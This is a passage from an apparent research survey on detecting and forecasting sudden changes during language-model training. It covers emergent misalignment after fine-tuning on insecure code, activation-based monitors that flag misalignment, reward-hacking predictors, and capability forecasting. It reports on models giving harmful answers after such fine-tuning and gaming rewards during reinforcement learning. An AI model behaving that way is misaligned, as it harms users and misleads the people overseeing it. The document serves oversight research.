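By step 1,000, Yang could already tell which of the autoencoder's features would become easy to interpret. Yang scored each feature by how often the tokens that activate it most strongly belong to the same part of speech. The top tenth of features at step 1,000 had an average score of 0.82 at the end of training, compared with 0.47 for the bottom tenth and 0.22 expected by chance. This is useful for training autoencoders, but it doesn't show when Pythia acquired the features.

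On the language model's own activations, the ratio was above 1 from the start. These activations vary about 380 times as much in their widest direction as in an average one, so β_c is very small. Yang found the same problem in a small language model trained from scratch and observed no crossing. In its present form, the ratio therefore can't show when structure first appears in a language model.

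### Fine-tuning that makes a model misaligned

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment is a good test for transition detectors because fine-tuning is short enough to repeat many times with closely spaced checkpoints.

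Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open-weight models with up to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, and on secure code for comparison. Every few training steps, they had the current checkpoint complete 240 neutral sentence openings three times each, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". Another language model scored the completions. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned with both random seeds, while three other models did so with one.

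In the affected runs, the models had learned 93 per cent of the coding task on average before misalignment became detectable. Schreiber and Goldstein measured this at the last checkpoint where a model's answers were not significantly worse than those of the model trained on secure code. In one DeepSeek run, the answers stayed close to the comparison model's until step 8 of 40, then quickly got worse. A developer watching only progress on the coding task would have seen little sign of the change. Stopping at a fixed step wouldn't have been reliable either, because the last safe checkpoint for Qwen3-235B was at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other.

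The change may have started earlier than these figures show, since a real difference could be too small to be significant in 720 answers. Measurements of behaviour are also uncertain. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the choice of prompts. Researchers who rely on it can mistake a loss of ability for a change in behaviour, and can miss large shifts in particular behaviours when the rate is low.

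### Do internal and behavioural changes coincide?

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for a sudden turn in the path of the weights during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Training changed only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. At each checkpoint, they measured the angle between the direction back to the adapter's weights five steps earlier and the direction forward to its weights five steps later. The cosine of this angle is −1 if the weights are moving in a straight line and +1 if they have completely reversed direction.

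The cosine spiked near step 200 of the first phase, but the spike did not match the rise in misaligned answers. In later phases the cosine rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. Part of this comparison is loose, because the spike comes from a very small adapter, while the misalignment curve that Rao and colleagues cite for it comes from a larger one. They also found that the behaviour depended on answer length, a superficial property of the data. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model and protect it against the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again.

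Measuring activations has worked better than tracking the path of the weights. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that a "toxic persona" feature was active in every emergently misaligned model examined. Strengthening the feature made models more misaligned and weakening it made them less so, which is evidence that it helps to cause the behaviour. Measuring it sometimes revealed that a training procedure would cause misalignment before sampled answers showed any.

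Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of monitoring more systematically in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They chose seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each trait, they instructed the original model either to show it or to do the opposite, and used the difference in average activations as the trait's direction. Every ten steps during fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its average activations had moved along each direction. They then used a statistical model to predict the misalignment rate from these seven numbers.

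They fitted the monitor on four datasets and tested it on three others, using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6 per cent of its valid answers were misaligned. Of 468 test checkpoints, 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed four of these (1.8 per cent) and raised false alarms on five of the 251 safe ones (2.0 per cent). In 20 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm at or before the first dangerous checkpoint. Because this count includes alarms at that checkpoint itself, the result shows that activations can replace a slower behavioural test, but not how much warning they give.

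Total movement would have been a poor warning sign of misalignment. Two fine-tuned Llama models had moved equally far along the main direction of change, but one gave misaligned answers 4 per cent of the time and the other 29 per cent. The combination of all seven traits distinguished the two models. Harmless fine-tuning can also move the activations a long way, which may help explain why Rao and colleagues saw so many turns unrelated to behaviour. Nghiem and colleagues linked their measurements to behaviour by fitting them to examples of misaligned models, whereas a turn in the weights may have many causes.

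### Cost, false alarms and checkpoint spacing in large models

Some of these measurements take little enough computation to use on large models. Verma's attention measures use numbers the network has already calculated, and computing them every ten steps added about 3 per cent to the training time. Estimating the local learning coefficient takes more computation because it requires many slightly altered copies of the weights. Each estimate in Verma's comparison used three series of 200 samples. The results of the two methods had a correlation of 0.46 over 11 checkpoints, with a confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.82, so it isn't clear whether the attention measures can replace the local learning coefficient.

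Comparing outputs also takes little compute relative to training. Arnold and colleagues generated 1,536 continuations of ten tokens for each of 27 prompts, or about 415,000 tokens per checkpoint, while Pythia processed about 2.1 billion training tokens between these checkpoints. Scoring the texts with neighbouring checkpoints requires additional compute, but the total is still small. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor takes little compute to run but a lot to set up, because they first needed 12 fine-tuning runs for each model, with behavioural scores at every checkpoint.

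Longer runs produce more false alarms. A monitor that wrongly flags 2 per cent of safe checkpoints will produce about 20 false alarms in a run with 1,000 safe checkpoints. A low threshold can also make the word "transition" almost meaningless. Jithendrakumar (2026), in *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets*, counted a transition in image networks whenever the separation between classes changed by more than 5 per cent of its initial value. The deepest networks averaged almost nine transitions in runs with only about ten measurements. Networks with fewer transitions were more accurate on the standard CIFAR-10 images, but this relationship disappeared among networks of the same depth.

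Saved checkpoints can also be too far apart. By Aoyama and colleagues' timing law, induction heads begin to form in the Pythia models after about 390 steps, so checkpoints 1,000 steps apart would skip from the untrained network to one in which the heads have already begun to form. Larger batches widen the gap in tokens. With 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, the first 1,000 steps cover 4.2 billion tokens, but by the same law the heads begin to form at about 1.3 billion. Checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would cover the early period with few files, but the widening gaps could miss later changes, which can be just as brief. Developers can avoid the problem by computing measurements during training without saving the weights, but outside researchers depend on the checkpoints developers release.

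Model size is another gap in the evidence. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment from insecure code only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, whereas Nghiem and colleagues tested models with at most 14 billion. The smaller models did become misaligned after training on other data, such as bad medical advice, so researchers can study the effect in them. But the monitor may need recalibration for a different architecture, a longer run or a model that is already partly misaligned. When Nghiem and colleagues let fine-tuning change all the weights instead of a small adapter, the total movement levelled off within ten steps and no longer showed how far the process had gone.

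A detector is useful during training only if developers have decided in advance how to respond to an alarm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes a procedure in which developers choose a quantity to monitor, set limits for it before training, and respond to a breach by changing the data or returning to an earlier checkpoint. They then test whether the unwanted change comes back. Researchers have demonstrated the individual steps, but according to the survey, no published system had carried out the whole procedure at scale as of November 2026.

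## Could transitions in a frontier training run be predicted beforehand?

An alarm during training leaves developers little time to prepare, so a forecast would be more useful. Developers could try to predict that some new ability will appear, where the boundary for a particular ability lies, or what the network will represent beyond that boundary. It is fairly safe to predict that a larger model will gain some new ability, but developers can't use that prediction to choose which tests to run. Predicting what a network will represent, such as a general procedure instead of memorised answers, usually requires a theory of the task. Most forecasting research tries to locate the boundary for an ability the researchers chose in advance.

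### Extrapolating from small models

The simplest approach is to measure a threshold in small models, fit a formula and extend it to a large one. Few thresholds have such a formula:

| Threshold | Fitted law | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency at which a model stores a fact | Falls as model size to the power 1.152 | From a study of models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters |
| Tokens before induction heads begin to form | Grows with batch size (power 0.63) and context size (power 0.38) | 50 million to 7 billion parameters, 500 to 2 million tokens per step |
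| Learning rate at which small transformers generalise in modular addition | Inversely proportional to weight decay | Thirtyfold range of weight decay |
| Number of tasks at which a transformer solves new regression tasks | Roughly doubles when the dimension doubles | 8 to 32 dimensions |

Only the first two come from language models of different sizes. For facts, the measured exponent is slightly smaller than the one in Gu and colleagues' theory. If a model is 100 times larger, its threshold frequency is about 200 times lower with the measured exponent and 370 times lower with the theoretical one. An error of less than a factor of two would be acceptable for many purposes, if the law holds over that range.

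Applying the law for induction heads to very large batches also requires extrapolation. With 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step, eight times the largest step in Aoyama and colleagues' data, the law puts their formation at about 2.1 billion tokens, or 128 steps. A developer could use this estimate to decide when to save early checkpoints, but only because researchers already know what induction heads are and how to measure them.

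Extrapolation also needs small models on both sides of the boundary. Models below the threshold for a set of facts score close to zero, whether they are just below it or far below it. Gu and colleagues therefore warn that tests on small models may give little or no indication of what a larger model will learn from a small source of data. A developer who tests such a source on a small model may discard it, even though the large model would have learned from it.

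### Fine-tuning weaker models

Fine-tuning can produce a signal where ordinary tests show none. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used it to estimate when models would begin to solve a task from a few examples in the prompt. They describe a model's score by

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing and A sets how fast the score rises. E is the loss at which the ability appears. A model that has been fine-tuned on the task starts to improve at a higher loss, so a weaker model can already show the ability. More fine-tuning data moves E further, roughly according to

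E = C + k(log D)^a,

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and C, k and *a* are fitted constants. Suppose that E is 2.1 with 10,000 examples, 2.0 with 1,000 and 1.9 with 100. Continuing the pattern to ten examples, the number in the prompt, puts the threshold for the ordinary model at 1.8.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open language models. They fitted the law to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters, most of which scored near chance, and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats of the measured one (a nat is the unit of a loss based on natural logarithms). They then removed the strongest checkpoints from the fit to find out how early the method would have worked. The lead is the training compute of the first model with the ability, divided by that of the strongest model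 the forecast needed:

| Task | Lead in compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

These are the earliest successful forecasts, and on GSM8K a forecast from a stronger checkpoint narrowly failed. Snell and colleagues also tested APPS, a collection of difficult programming problems, of which the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters solved at most 0.16 per cent. After fine-tuning these models, they predicted that the ability would appear about 0.15 nats below the loss of the largest one. They converted this to 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. By the same conversion, the tolerance of 0.1 nats is generous, because it corresponds to a little under a threefold increase in parameters.

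The APPS forecast remains untested, because checking it would take a larger model trained on the same data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still cites the original fourfold lead and no later test of the method. Snell and colleagues contrast their lead with the thousandfold extrapolation that OpenAI reported for GPT-4, but that extrapolation was for abilities that smaller models already had.

It isn't clear why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It may speed up a change that would have happened anyway, or bring out an ability the model already has. The method also needs training examples of the ability, which are hard to collect for an agent that has to combine many skills.

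### Deriving a boundary from the data

A theory of the data could predict the boundary without needing a model that already has the ability. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, tried this with an artificial language. Its sentences link entities, such as "man", to properties, such as "tall". The language has 900 entities and 18,000 properties in ten classes, and an entity can have any property in its class. The model sees only some of the valid pairs during training and has to infer the rest.

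The theory treats each entity-property pair the model has learned as a link in a network. If "man" and "lawyer" share one property, the model may infer that they share others. With few links, the network consists of small separate clusters. Percolation theory, which studies how such clusters join, gives the point at which one cluster begins to cover a large part of a class.

Suppose a class has *e* entities and *k* properties, and each pair is linked with probability *p*. An entity then has about *pk* properties, and each of those leads to about *pe* other entities. Two steps along the links multiply the number of entities reached by *p*²*ek*. The cluster keeps growing if this number is above 1, so the threshold is

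*p* = 1/√(*ek*).

With 90 entities and 1,800 properties in a class, *p* is 0.0025, or about 400 of the 162,000 possible links. Four times as many properties would require twice as many links. The transition is continuous and gets sharper with more entities and properties.

Lubana and colleagues trained transformers on versions of the language with different numbers of properties. As predicted, the number of training steps before the models began to infer unseen pairs grew as the square root of the number of properties. The theory doesn't give the number of steps itself, because that also depends on how many examples a model needs to learn one pair.

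The models also had to put scrambled sentences back in order, a skill that builds on these pairs. For sentences about properties, the delay before they could do this grew as the number of properties to the power 1.5. Doubling the number of entities raised this exponent to nearly 2, while the exponent for inferring pairs stayed at 0.5. The researchers have no explanation for either value.

In this experiment, the theory also described what the model would represent beyond the boundary, namely the classes. But the researchers had written the language, so they already knew its classes. For ordinary text, someone would first have to find the equivalent structure, which Lubana and colleagues leave to future work.

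### How many jumps can make a smooth curve

Developers can predict the total loss of a large model quite accurately from smaller ones, but individual skills may still change suddenly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that a network learns many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. Each is either learned or not, and the network learns the most frequently useful ones first.

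Suppose that the *k*-th skill is useful on a share 0.61/*k*² of all predictions (the 0.61 makes the shares add up to 1). Let a missing skill add 1 to the loss whenever the model needs it, and let a learned skill add nothing. After the model has learned *n* skills, the remaining loss is roughly 0.61/*n*. If the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, and the first takes 100 steps, the *k*-th takes 100*k*² steps:

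| Skill | Arrives at step | Loss afterwards | Drop in the loss when it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 10,000 | 0.058 | 10% |
| 100th | 1 million | 0.0060 | 1% |
| 1,000th | 100 million | 0.00061 | 0.1% |

The network learns each skill in a single jump, but the later jumps are too small to see. The total loss follows a power law, halving each time the number of training steps quadruples.

If skills 50 and 200 swap frequencies, the list of frequencies stays the same, and so does the loss curve. But skill 50 now arrives at step 4 million instead of step 250,000. Even a perfect forecast of the total loss could not distinguish these cases. To predict when a skill will arrive, the forecast would have to be combined with an estimate of how often that skill helps with prediction, which Michaud and colleagues suggest as a way of forecasting abilities.

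The timing also depends on the optimiser. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training time. For adaptive optimisers, the paper proposes the Domino model, in which a skill's arrival time is proportional to its position in the order. Under this model, the swap would delay the skill by a factor of 4 instead of 16.

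Michaud and colleagues built a task that fits their assumptions. It has 500 subtasks whose frequencies follow a power law. In each one, the network must compute whether three particular bits out of 100 contain an odd number of ones. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, while the average loss fell smoothly.

Their evidence from language models is weaker. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size of Pythia model, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. This could mean that most predictions use several skills, or that learning is gradual. They had only one run per size, so some of the sharp drops may be noise. They also grouped 10,000 predictions by how similarly each would change the model's weights. Group sizes fell with an exponent of about −1.24, while the model's scaling law implies −1.08, and the uncertainty is at least 0.2. A smooth loss curve is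 compatible with hidden jumps but isn't evidence for them, because the superposition account of scaling also produces a smooth loss without separate skills.

### What makes a frontier run harder to predict

Developers normally train their largest model only once, so they can't average over random seeds. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* compared ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated pattern. All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters did, but at different points in training. If this trend continues, the seed has less effect on whether a large model learns such a skill, but still affects when it does.

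A new frontier model usually differs from earlier ones in data and architecture as well as size. OpenLLaMA is a fairly clean test of the effect of data, because its first and second versions differ only in their training text. The second version began to answer MMLU questions at a higher loss on the same validation text, so a loss threshold measured on the first version would have been wrong for the second. The fine-tuning method predicted which version would improve first, but it needed checkpoints from both.

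Real data also contain many thresholds. Suppose the facts in a test differ a thousandfold in frequency. By the law for facts, a model would have to grow about 400-fold to go from storing only the most common facts to storing the rarest as well. The average score would rise gradually over this range, which makes it easier to predict but means there is no single boundary.

After pretraining, developers also use reinforcement learning. None of the laws above covers this stage, and a model can gain abilities during it that its pretraining loss doesn't reflect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a predictor of reward hacking in this stage, in which a model earns high rewards while the quality of its answers falls. The predictor uses measurements such as the diversity of the model's outputs and has a ROC-AUC of 0.82. Given one case that leads to reward hacking and one that doesn't, it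 assigns the higher risk to the first 82 per cent of the time. This is well above chance, but the predictor only forecasts the next stretch of training and doesn't give the position of a boundary.

### Forecasts that researchers have scored

The best evidence that transitions can be predicted comes from forecasts made before their outcomes were known. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers on an artificial language with identical settings but different random seeds. The models learned to copy repeated text after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. The warning sign was the formation of a previous-token head, an attention head that induction heads normally rely on.

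This head formed a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared, and the order in which the 30 networks formed it almost perfectly matched the order in which they learned to copy. Ranking the networks by when their training loss crossed the best threshold worked equally well, but gave only 50 steps of warning. Howe used half of the networks for calibration and predicted a window of about 300 steps for each of the other 15, all of which learned to copy within their windows.

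Howe then fixed the rule before testing it on new networks. It was right for all 10 wider networks and 9 of 10 networks trained on another language. It raised no false alarms for networks that could not learn to copy, either because their data had no repetition or because they had only one layer.

Two further experiments were designed to break the rule, and both did. In the first, the previous token was useful for a reason unrelated to copying. The head formed in all ten networks that could not learn to copy, so the rule gave ten false alarms. Also requiring an early sign of copying in the network's behaviour removed all of them. In the second, halving the learning rate or the batch size made the gap between the head forming and the ability appearing about 2.3 times longer. A rule based on proportions still held, because the ability arrived at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the warning. This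 rule was right for all five networks in a final test with a new learning rate.

But the proportional rule is much less precise. If the warning comes at step 5,500, the window runs from about step 6,100 to 7,500, nearly as wide as the whole spread between seeds in the original experiment. Five successes are also weak evidence, since a rule that is right 70 per cent of the time would get all five right 17 per cent of the time. The proportional rule is useful mainly when the settings have changed and nobody knows how long training will take.

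Howe found the same warning sign in models trained on natural language. In the public checkpoints of Pythia and two generations of OLMo, the previous-token head also appeared before the model could copy. In OLMo-2, it was already present after 1 billion tokens. The models tested have at most about a billion parameters, and there is only one run for each set of settings. For most abilities that worry developers, nobody knows of a comparable precursor. To measure false alarms, developers would also need networks that can't acquire the ability. Frontier developers don't have any, though Howe argues that they could train some.

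Other forecasts don't need a precursor. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes attempts to predict which training texts a large model will memorise, using smaller models or an early part of the same run. Missing a text is worse than a false alarm, because it can mean training a full model that leaks the text, whereas a false alarm wastes only a little compute on a trial run. The survey also describes persona vectors, which are trait directions like those in Nghiem and colleagues' monitor. Before fine-tuning begins, researchers can compare the training data with these directions to find examples likely to strengthen a trait. This is a rare case of predicting what a model will represent, but it covers only traits that researchers have named and doesn't predict a threshold.

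### How often developers test

Even a rough forecast can help developers decide when to test. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google assesses a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before the model's first external release. It also tests various checkpoints after post-training runs for large changes in capability. The framework sets alert thresholds below the critical levels, so that a model should trigger an alert before it can reach a critical level between two full assessments. If fast progress makes this safety margin too small, Google may test more often or change the thresholds. There is no fixed testing interval in compute or months, so the size of the margin depends on an implicit forecast of how fast capabilities will grow.

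Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that the company can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has passed a risk threshold. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI's analysis of the February 2026 version, the company committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months. The reports cover its public models and internal models that could pose significant additional risks.

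To compare the fine-tuning method's lead with this interval, one must convert the lead from compute to time. Anthropic's example of normal progress is a ninefold yearly increase in effective compute, which combines more computing power with more efficient algorithms. At that pace, a 4.3-fold lead equals about eight months and a 1.9-fold lead about three and a half. If effective compute can stand in for the training compute that Snell and colleagues measured, the 4.3-fold lead would cover the gap between two reports, but the 1.9-fold lead might not.

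Within a training run, it makes more sense to measure the interval between tests in steps than in months. If a precursor typically appears 84 per cent of the way from the start of training to the appearance of an ability, as in Howe's networks, each test should come at most 19 per cent later in training than the one before. About 27 tests would then cover a run from the 1 per cent mark to the end. Allowing for the shortest gaps that Howe observed would raise the number to about 45.
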